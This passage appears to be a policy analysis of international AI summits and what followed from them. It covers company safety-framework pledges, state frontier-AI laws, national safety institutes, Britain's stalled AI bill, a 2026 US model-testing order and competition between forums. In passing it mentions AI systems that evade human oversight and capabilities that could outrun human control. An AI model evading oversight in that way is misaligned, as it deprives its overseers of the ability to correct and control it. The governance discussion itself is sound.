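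Cohere signed the Seoul pledge, which promised a framework about severe risks, with thresholds. Doubts about the evidence might have been a good reason not to sign, but they are a weaker reason for leaving out the main part of the promise afterwards. Cohere's position is consistent, though, and experts do disagree about how likely the extreme risks are. The company could also point out that the pledge applies only to frontier models.

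Critics object to what xAI did after making its promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document where developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. In August it published a final framework without the specific capability thresholds of its earlier draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

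### From pledge to law

Lawmakers have since adopted the idea of a published framework and added duties that the Seoul pledge lacked. The details for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Rules | Who they cover | Duty to have a framework | Main additions to the Seoul pledge |
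|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, if they sign | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office | Measurable risk levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large frontier developers | Write, follow and publish a framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
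| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The biggest change is that a company can no longer avoid the duty by declining to sign. This is partly true in the EU as well. Signing the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act's obligations are binding. The state laws are also narrower than the Seoul pledge because they apply only to large developers, so some of the smaller Seoul signatories probably fall outside them.

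The rules on thresholds are closer to the Seoul wording. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds and said that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed them. The EU Code requires measurable levels. California requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds. That provision is weaker than the companies' promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

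California goes further on enforcement. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also lead lawyers to advise companies to be vague, because a company that promises specific tests on specific dates is easier to fine than one that promises to "consider" testing "as appropriate". Many frameworks already use vague language of this kind. The audits in Illinois may help, because an auditor can examine what a company does as well as what it has written.

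### How much the summits contributed

The leading companies had safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul pledge, so this sequence does not by itself show that the pledge led to the laws. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first in September of that year, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, the month of the summit, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that these three companies had released detailed policies before they made the Seoul commitments, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the commitments as drawing on those policies.

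The organisers knew this. In its press release, Britain asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju mentioned the one her company had adopted the year before. Before Bletchley, the British government had already asked companies to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had recommended setting risk thresholds in advance, tying safeguards to each one and being ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. So the preparations for the first summit may have encouraged some of the early frameworks, though Anthropic and METR were working on the idea in any case.

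The Seoul pledge probably did more to spread frameworks than to introduce them. Four companies had one in September 2024, and twelve did by December 2025. The eight newcomers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) had all signed the pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two major Chinese developers, had neither signed it nor published a framework. This pattern is consistent with signing having made a difference, but companies that already meant to write a framework would also have been more willing to sign. Some of them also expected European regulation and had a reason to prepare for it.

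There is less direct evidence that the pledge influenced the laws. Velasco and colleagues said in January 2025 that the EU Code, then still a draft, had built on commitments from the summits, but they did not explain which parts. At Seoul, two experts had predicted something similar. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the pledge would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Both wanted regulation, and neither was describing how a legislature had reached its decision.

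Lawmakers could have found thresholds and safeguards in Anthropic's policy or the British paper as easily as in the Seoul text, so similar wording does not show which source they used. Researchers were also discussing how to turn company frameworks into regulation as early as 2023.

The summits probably made such a law easier to defend. A company can hardly call a framework impossible to write when a dozen companies, including several of its competitors, have written one. The signatories that published nothing also helped the case for legislation, by showing the limits of a voluntary promise. California could probably have passed SB 53 without the Seoul summit, because the leading American developers already had frameworks. But legislators would have had fewer examples to work from, and the remaining companies would have had a better excuse to resist.

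### The New Delhi pledges

In New Delhi on 19 February 2026, a group of companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a different kind of pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket also took part.

Companies made two voluntary commitments. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated data about how people use their AI systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reported that India's technology ministry wanted this data as evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". The second was to do more to test their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially those of the Global South.

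Both commitments are useful. Governments know little about how workers use AI, and the companies have the data. Better testing in other languages could also improve safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. But neither deals with what a company should do if its model turns out to be dangerous, which was the main subject at Seoul. They are also easier for companies to meet than the Seoul commitments, because companies already collect usage data and have a commercial reason to make their products work in more languages.

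Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long called for binding rules, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, was more critical. He said participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

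## What the summits changed in national policy

In the months after each AI summit, governments founded institutes, promised bills and wrote rules for AI developers. They would have done some of this without any summit, just as Biden would probably have issued his executive order without Bletchley.

### Four possible effects

A summit can lead a government to adopt a policy it would not otherwise have adopted, bring forward one it had already planned, change a policy's wording, or only provide a place to announce it. Each effect should leave different evidence.

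| Effect of the summit | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Created the policy | No plan before the summit, and officials or documents that trace the policy to it |
| Brought it forward | A plan with a later date or none, which officials then tied to the summit |
| Reworded it | Drafts that differ before and after, or the summit's language in the final policy |
| Only provided the occasion | A budget, text and timetable that officials had settled beforehand and did not change |

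The evidence is rarely this clear. Governments keep most of their drafts private, and the officials who talk about a summit have usually helped to organise it. Comparing governments that attended with similar ones that did not would help, but nearly every government with an ambitious AI policy was invited.

How much credit a summit deserves for a policy also depends on whether a government could have acted alone. Any country can found an institute or pass a law by itself, so a summit should get credit for these only if there is some sign that it made a difference. A joint body needs several governments to agree, and a summit can give them a place to do that.

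### The national safety institutes

Britain was preparing to test AI models before Sunak pledged in June 2023 to hold the summit. In April, the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In the last week of October, Sunak announced a permanent institute, which took over the taskforce's work.

Britain would therefore have had such a team without the summit, though the summit probably hastened the decision to make it permanent, because Sunak had an obvious reason to announce something lasting just before his guests arrived. The team has since survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, told MPs in November 2026 that Sunak deserved credit for founding "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate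 with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The institute had worked on cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start, and a rebranding of this kind takes longer than three days to prepare, so any effect the summit had was mostly on the wording. After Vance's speech in Paris, ministers may have wanted a name the US government would like better.

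The institute's current funding is hard to determine. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but the new sum also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The columnist Parmy Olson called the institute "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world", in a comment reprinted in The Week's *AI*.

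In October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 29 November it sent Burnham a letter warning, with considerable stated uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. He read passages to MPs the next day and proposed international "guardrails" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He said the institute had prompted his intervention, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Bletchley's largest effect on British policy may therefore have come three years after the summit, through the institute's advice to a later prime minister.

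The evidence that the summit led to the American institute is weaker. The Americans had probably been planning the institute for months and used Bletchley mainly to announce it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that the Biden administration set up its model testing to mirror the safety institutes in Britain and the EU. That suggests some borrowing, though Britain had announced its institute only six days before the Americans announced theirs, and the EU's AI Office did not exist until 2024.

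The American AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It still tests models before release, under voluntary agreements, for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. According to Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot*, Google, xAI and Microsoft signed such agreements in May 2026, and the centre's deals with Anthropic and OpenAI continued. The centre is still operating almost two years after Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

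Japan, South Korea and India are better candidates for policies that the summits created:

- Japan opened its institute in February 2024, three months after Bletchley, inside an existing public agency for information technology.
- South Korea promised one as host of the Seoul summit in May 2024 and opened it that November.
- India announced one in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit that Modi co-chaired, and organised it as a central office working with universities and research institutes.

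Japan, South Korea and India had not announced AI safety institutes before the Bletchley summit, and all three used the British name. South Korea and India were also due to host or co-host a summit. The main alternative explanation is that governments copied the British institute independently of the summits. Japan led the G7's work on AI in 2023 and was in frequent contact with London and Washington, so its officials could have copied the institute without going to Bletchley. The summits probably helped by creating an expectation that serious participants would have an institute, which would explain South Korea's and India's decisions better than Japan's.

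### The network of institutes

Governments then joined their institutes in a network directly linked to a summit. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the network's work builds on the Seoul statement on AI safety science. The network dates from November 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The network's membership also suggests that the summits shaped it. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All of these except Kenya backed the leaders' texts at Seoul, and Germany and Italy are the only countries that backed them without having a seat of their own in the network. India is not a member, even though it has an institute and has hosted a summit. Similar governments might have set up a network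 through the G7 or the OECD, but its membership would probably have been different.

Members have met in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and, in July 2026, Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference. They compare methods for evaluating AI systems. The same model can get quite different scores depending on how a tester sets up the task, and governments can't pool their results until they know why.

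In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced after the San Diego meeting. The new name dropped the word "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The name describes the work quite accurately. It also made membership easier for an American administration that disliked talk of safety, and the members presumably accepted a clumsy name to keep the United States in.

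There is little sign so far that the network changes its members' domestic policies. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, wrote that the preliminary consensus at San Diego "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft guidance on automated tests. It added that CAISI would keep using the network to advocate for American interests. On this account, the United States mainly influences the other members, rather than the reverse. The smaller institutes may well borrow more than they contribute, since they have fewer staff and less access to unreleased models.

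### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio is the clearest result of the Bletchley summit. Each country represented there could nominate an expert to the report's advisory panel. This gave the report the backing of nearly thirty governments, which a survey of AI risks by Bengio alone would not have had.

The ministers asked for a summary of the evidence, without recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, in January 2025. The writers found that the field moved too fast for an annual report, so they published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Each major edition appeared in the weeks before a summit, so the summits gave the writers deadlines.

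Few official documents show a government using the International AI Safety Report to make a decision. The best example comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI, and their final report of June 2025 cited the International AI Safety Report on the risks. In the opening findings of SB 53, the state's law on large AI developers, legislators credited the group with sound principles for policy.

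The link between the Bletchley summit and California's law is real but weak. The academics used much other evidence, including the histories of the tobacco and energy industries. Bengio's report makes no recommendations, so they cannot have taken the law's duties on publication and whistleblowers from it. But it could support the claim that the risks were serious enough to need a law, which is roughly what the ministers at Bletchley had wanted it to do.

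Bengio also chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice. He probably brought some of the report's reasoning to that work, but he held most of those views before Bletchley, and nobody can separate the report's influence from his own.

### Britain's AI bill

Legislation is a harder test of the summits' influence, because passing a law demands more of a government than publishing a report. Most AI laws have long histories separate from the summits. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law seven months after the Seoul summit, but its members had been debating such bills for about four years. Hosting the summit may have helped them pass the law.

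Britain started the summit series but still has no law on frontier AI. Sunak's government did not want one in 2023. The Labour government that replaced his promised in July 2024 to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. That November, Kyle said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

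Bletchley had shaped this plan. The duty Kyle described would make the testing agreement legally binding on much the same handful of companies. Labour might have regulated AI without the first summit, but it would probably have started from a different idea, such as licensing or consumer protection.

The government never published the AI bill. In 2025 ministers delayed it by at least a year while they worked on a broader version that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention an AI bill, as IAPP (2026), a professional body for privacy specialists, noted. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observed that the government had chosen to put AI measures into laws on particular sectors.

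The argument resumed that October, when the Cabinet Office said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to deal with dangers such as AI systems that evade human oversight. Within days, ministers had tabled a new clause to the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

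In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to access models or halt a release. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model, disclosure of an incident, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

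Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027, and he indicated to MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner, but the government has no timetable for a bill.

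His business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main reason was that a country that legally required testing before release might lose access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

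Reynolds has a point about unreleased models. The companies that build them are mostly American, and Britain cannot inspect a model on a server in California without the owner's cooperation. A company under no obligation can stop cooperating. The point is weaker for models on sale. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the EU already does this for a larger market. A duty to report serious incidents to the government is also unlikely to make a company leave the country.

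Summits can also slow down legislation, an effect that the British case shows but the four effects leave out. Kyle had planned to write Britain's voluntary access arrangement into law. But the arrangement had helped make Britain's institute the best of its kind, and by 2026 the risk of losing that advantage had become one of the government's reasons not to legislate. The prospect of a global agreement also gives ministers a respectable reason to wait. Other causes of the delay were their wish for good relations with Washington and an unresolved dispute about copyright.

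### How the United States returned to model testing

The best evidence against giving the summits much credit is the US policy reversal in early 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office. The order, the most ambitious national policy linked to any of the summits, had lasted less than fifteen months. Three weeks later, Vice President Vance was in Paris warning other governments against regulation. If the summits had produced a lasting American commitment to test frontier models, it should have been evident then.

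The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 for reasons unrelated to a summit. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). A former Commerce Department employee told Axios that officials "got spooked with Mythos". In early May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about a process in which companies would release new models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

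The journalist Tina Nguyen, quoted in The Week, gave two further reasons. Other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, and David Sacks, the White House adviser who had done the most to hold off regulation, had lost his post in March. Only the first reason involves international politics, and she was writing about national regulation, not summit declarations.

The order still nearly failed when the White House cancelled the signing, planned for 21 May, about three hours beforehand. Some of the heads of leading AI companies invited to it were already on planes. Sacks had phoned the president that morning and, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow the country in its competition with China. Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's allies, on the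 other hand, had just urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Most of it concerns the government's own defences against AI-assisted hacking, but one section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with new models and works like this:

1. The National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models have such advanced cyber abilities that they count as "covered frontier models".
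2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into that group.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also specifies that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Biden's order, which Trump revoked, had required leading developers to report their test results, so the new policy requires less of companies on this point. However, it includes a Treasury-led centre for finding and repairing software flaws, which goes beyond anything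 in Biden's order.

None of the four effects fits this order well. The New Delhi summit had closed in February, and the next one was a year away. The order's text mentions no summit and uses none of the summits' language. Axios reported that officials were considering acting before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, which would have repeated the pattern of 2023. But Trump went to Beijing without signing anything, and the White House was still arguing about whether to issue an order.

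The summits may have helped the US government prepare to test AI models, to whatever extent Bletchley contributed to the founding in 2023 of the institute that became CAISI. When officials wanted to test models in a hurry, CAISI was already doing so and had staff, methods and signed agreements. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that the planned process "did not come out of nowhere" and would largely have extended CAISI's existing work. But the order gives the decisive judgement to the National Security Agency, while CAISI's parent agency is only one of several bodies to be consulted. Even without CAISI, the administration would almost certainly have found somebody to do the testing, because Mythos was in the news.

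### Whether governments keep their summit promises

Researchers have studied this question for much longer at the G7 than at the AI summits. Each year, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects some of the leaders' promises and checks what each member does to keep them. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. The group converts the average into a percentage, but this is not the share of promises kept. A score of 50% means that members typically did part of what they had promised.

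The G7 Research Group chose 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, to assess, according to its *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit*. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) covers government action from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026.

Overall, G7 members average 78%. For digital technology, including AI, the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* gives 74%, based on 22 commitments:

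| Digital and AI commitments made in | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 100% |
| 2018 | 75% |
| 2019 | 72% |
| 2023 | 97% |
| 2024 | 94% |
| 2025, by December | 83% |

The 74% average looks noticeably too low, since the lowest score for any year is 72% and several are above 90%. Britain has the best record in this field, at 90%, followed by the EU and Canada.

These scores are high, and a government can reasonably quote them in defence of summits. But they measure whether a member acted in line with a promise, whatever the reason. Leaders tend to promise what their officials are already doing, and then comply by continuing it. The 97% score, for example, was for 2023, the year of the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, when the United States, Britain and the EU were all working on AI policies of their own.

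Members seem to comply less with more demanding commitments. By December 2025, compliance was only 25% on the one Kananaskis trade commitment the group assessed, on critical mineral supplies. One commitment after six months is thin evidence, though the result is what one would expect. The sample is also small. In *G7 France*, Scott counted 70 commitments on AI and related technologies in 2025, about two-thirds of them on AI, and the group had assessed six by the end of that year.

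The results only partly apply to the AI summits. Seven governments and the EU attend every G7 summit, their sherpas stay in touch all year, and each leader can expect to see the others again in twelve months. The AI summits have a changing guest list, no such routine and a new agenda each time. Their declarations also contain few promises that anyone could score. A researcher could check whether the Seoul ministers produced their proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but could hardly check a resolution to act "as appropriate".

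The company pledges from Seoul are easier to put on the same scale. The tracker results cited by the ITU show that six companies fully met the pledge, four partly met it and six failed. By the Toronto method, that is a score of 50%, compared with 78% for the G7. The comparison is imperfect because companies are not governments, and the Seoul pledge committed most of them to something new, which the typical G7 promise does not. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well participants comply when a pledge goes beyond what they already planned to do.

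## How governments choose between forums

The G7's fairly high compliance scores are probably partly due to its small, stable membership. But a government can't use the G7 to reach China or most developing countries, so it has to choose a forum according to what it wants to achieve. By 2026 governments had many forums to choose from. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes meetings in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai, nearly all within about six weeks.

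### What a government looks for

Membership usually matters most, because it determines who can agree to a text and who can block it. G7 members can discuss keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies because China isn't a member. At the UN, China would take part in that discussion, as would many countries that buy from both China and the G7.

Forums also move at different speeds. Governments promised a global dialogue on AI in the UN's Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, and the first session opened in July 2026. Britain organised the Bletchley summit in less than five months. Two leaders meeting alone can reach an agreement in an afternoon, though their officials will have spent weeks preparing it.

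A government tends to have less control over the wording of a text as more governments take part. It can write its own national plan exactly as it likes, but that plan commits no other government. When it hosts a summit, it writes the first draft, and in the UN General Assembly it is one of 193 members.

A forum has legitimacy when the people its decisions affect accept that it had some right to make them. The UN has the best claim to this because every country has a vote there. In the consultation before the UN's 2026 dialogue, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked helping countries build their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups consulted put safety first. A forum of rich countries might well have started with safety too.

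Leaders sometimes choose a forum only for its audience. In September 2026 Trump used his speech to the UN to promote "super intelligence" as a better name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That same month his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was warning against any drift towards global governance. The General Assembly suited Trump because he could address every country without having to negotiate with any of them.

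### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever available body is most likely to produce the result one wants. The term comes from law, where it describes litigants looking for a friendly court. A government that dislikes all the existing forums can start a new one. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane used "regime shifting" for cases where dissatisfied governments take an issue to another existing body, and "competitive regime creation" for cases where they create a rival body.

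Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of overlapping institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive one, particularly when governments disagree and the facts are changing. Both conditions hold for AI. If talks stall in one forum, governments can continue in another, and a small group can work out a text that a larger group then adopts. For example, the OECD agreed its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them in June. The G20 endorsement included China, which is not an OECD member and had no part in drafting the OECD principles.

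The best-known argument against overlapping institutions is that they favor powerful states. *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, argues that having many narrow institutions makes it harder for weaker states to form coalitions and to trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. A powerful state that is losing in one body can also move the issue to another, which a weak state usually can't do.

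Staff time also limits which forums a government can take part in. France invited Kenya to the G7 summit in June 2026. That summit ended nineteen days before the UN dialogue opened in Geneva, and the Chinese conference in Shanghai began ten days after the dialogue closed. The American and Chinese governments have enough specialists to prepare for all of these meetings, but a government with three or four people working on AI has to skip some or send someone only to read out a statement.

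The disagreement is partly about whether forums pass work to each other, as happened with the 2019 principles, or compete for it, as when a government announces a new body because it expects to lose in the old one. Outsiders can't always tell which is happening, because the founders of a new forum nearly always say it will complement the others.

### Two plans in July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended about 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three days later Li Qiang, China's premier, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China published its own action plan for global AI governance the same day.

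| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A national plan published in Washington | A conference that China hosts every year |
| Offer to other countries | The "full AI technology stack", for those that join an American-led alliance | China's experience and products, especially for the Global South |
| International bodies | Oppose burdensome rules and Chinese influence in the existing ones | Add a new organisation, and treat the UN as the main channel |
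| Main complaint | Chinese companies have tried to shape standards on surveillance | A few countries and companies could keep AI for themselves |

Both governments wanted other countries to use their technology and presented this as a partnership. They differed more on where governments should discuss AI. The American government listed the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for AI, and complained that too many such efforts had produced heavy regulation or vague "codes of conduct". Li wanted more international institutions, some of them in Shanghai.

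There is little evidence that Li's speech was a reply to Trump's plan, although it came only three days later. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 and given his officials 180 days, which ran out on 22 July. The Shanghai conference takes place every summer, and the organisers announce the dates well in advance. These schedules explain the timing even if neither government considered the other. A proposal for an international organisation also takes more than three days to clear, so Li's staff could at most have adjusted the wording of his speech after 23 July.

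The closeness of the dates in July 2025 was probably a coincidence that both governments found convenient. American officials could have chosen to publish before Shanghai, but their own deadline is the simpler explanation. In 2023, Vice President Harris's aides told reporters that she wanted a finished executive order to take to Britain. No official on either side seems to have said anything comparable about the 2025 dates.

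According to Tanner and colleagues, President Xi Jinping continued to promote the organisation at the 2025 summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Its absence meant it could not object to the proposal there or offer the other governments a better one.

### Summer 2026

Five meetings between mid-June and late July 2026 show how governments spread their messages around.

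| Meeting | Dates | Who ran it | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June | France | Commitments on protecting children online |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington | 25–26 June | US State Department | A statement on growth through AI, signed by 35 countries |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | 6–7 July | UN, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs | A first discussion open to all UN members |
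| AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | 7–10 July | ITU, with Switzerland | A commission of national leaders and company executives |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | 17–20 July | China | An agreement to found the new AI organisation, signed by 29 countries |

At Évian, France brought governments and companies together, as it had at the Paris summit. It invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, and included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In the one on children, they backed chatbots that adjust their language to the user's age and joint action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also wanted to move from separate national rules towards a compatible framework.

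Child protection is a good subject for a group that disagrees about AI regulation, because no leader wants to be seen opposing it. Work can get lost even without overlap between forums, because a forum can drop its own. At the time of a ministers' meeting in May, G7 members had updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima Process, which produced the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, but the leaders then left the process out of their texts.

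The UN dialogue was the most inclusive of the five meetings. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, although La Télé had reported participants from just over 170 countries. The higher figure is probably the number entitled to attend. Organisers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance, with controls on autonomous weapons and a pledge on child safety, three weeks after the G7 had taken up the same subject.

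#### What each government backed

The United States took part in the dialogue at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying the technology in ways that preserve liberty. Kratsios had already accused the dialogue of creating an atmosphere of fear, so his office's choice of a less senior speaker was almost certainly deliberate. Sending her let the United States put its view on the record without giving the meeting much importance.

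American officials had put far more effort into Pax Silica, a group that the State Department started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other parts of the AI industry. Ten new partners joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24, and 35 countries, including the United States, signed the statement on AI and growth. The State Department also offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for related projects, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. This effort is consistent with the American position on global governance, because the United States objects to bodies where it might be outvoted and it founded Pax Silica itself.

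The EU used both settings. In Geneva, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top official for digital policy, argued for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Less than two weeks earlier, the EU had joined Pax Silica, along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. The EU needs chips and wants rules, and no single forum offers both.

Switzerland spoke in Geneva for a group of about forty countries. Rösti's themes there, human rights and the participation of developing countries, were already on the dialogue's agenda. A joint statement is a sensible tactic for smaller governments in a large meeting. The co-chairs have to reflect a statement from forty countries in their summary, but forty separate three-minute speeches would have been quickly forgotten. The statement also gave Switzerland, the next host of the AI summit series, some practice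 at finding words that many governments can accept.

China also used the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models. The Chinese government saved its larger announcements for Shanghai, where Xi presented China as the leading supporter of open-source AI and promised training for developing countries (Quartz, 2026).

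The agreement on the new organisation was the most concrete result of the summer. Tanner and colleagues give 29 signatories, whereas Asia Times (2026) reported partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South. The numbers match if China is the twenty-ninth. Officials plan to put the headquarters in Shanghai, at least provisionally. Governments normally still have to ratify such an agreement, fund the organisation and send people. But the organisation would then have a permanent staff, which the AI summit series has not acquired in three years.

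The organisation is too new for anyone to know how much it will compete with the UN. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and China supports the UN's work on AI. A country could easily belong to both. The two would start to compete if members took subjects such as technical standards to Shanghai because China has more influence there.

#### The UN's scientists and the company executives

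The UN dialogue had a preliminary scientific report to discuss, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

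Bengio now leads two international reports on much the same subject, including the one that came out of Bletchley. Tanner and colleagues write that participants in a July discussion organised by Brookings thought this overlap was partly why governments in different forums were converging on a common list of risks. Two reports that disagreed would have let each government quote the one it preferred, so the overlap is useful even though it looks wasteful.

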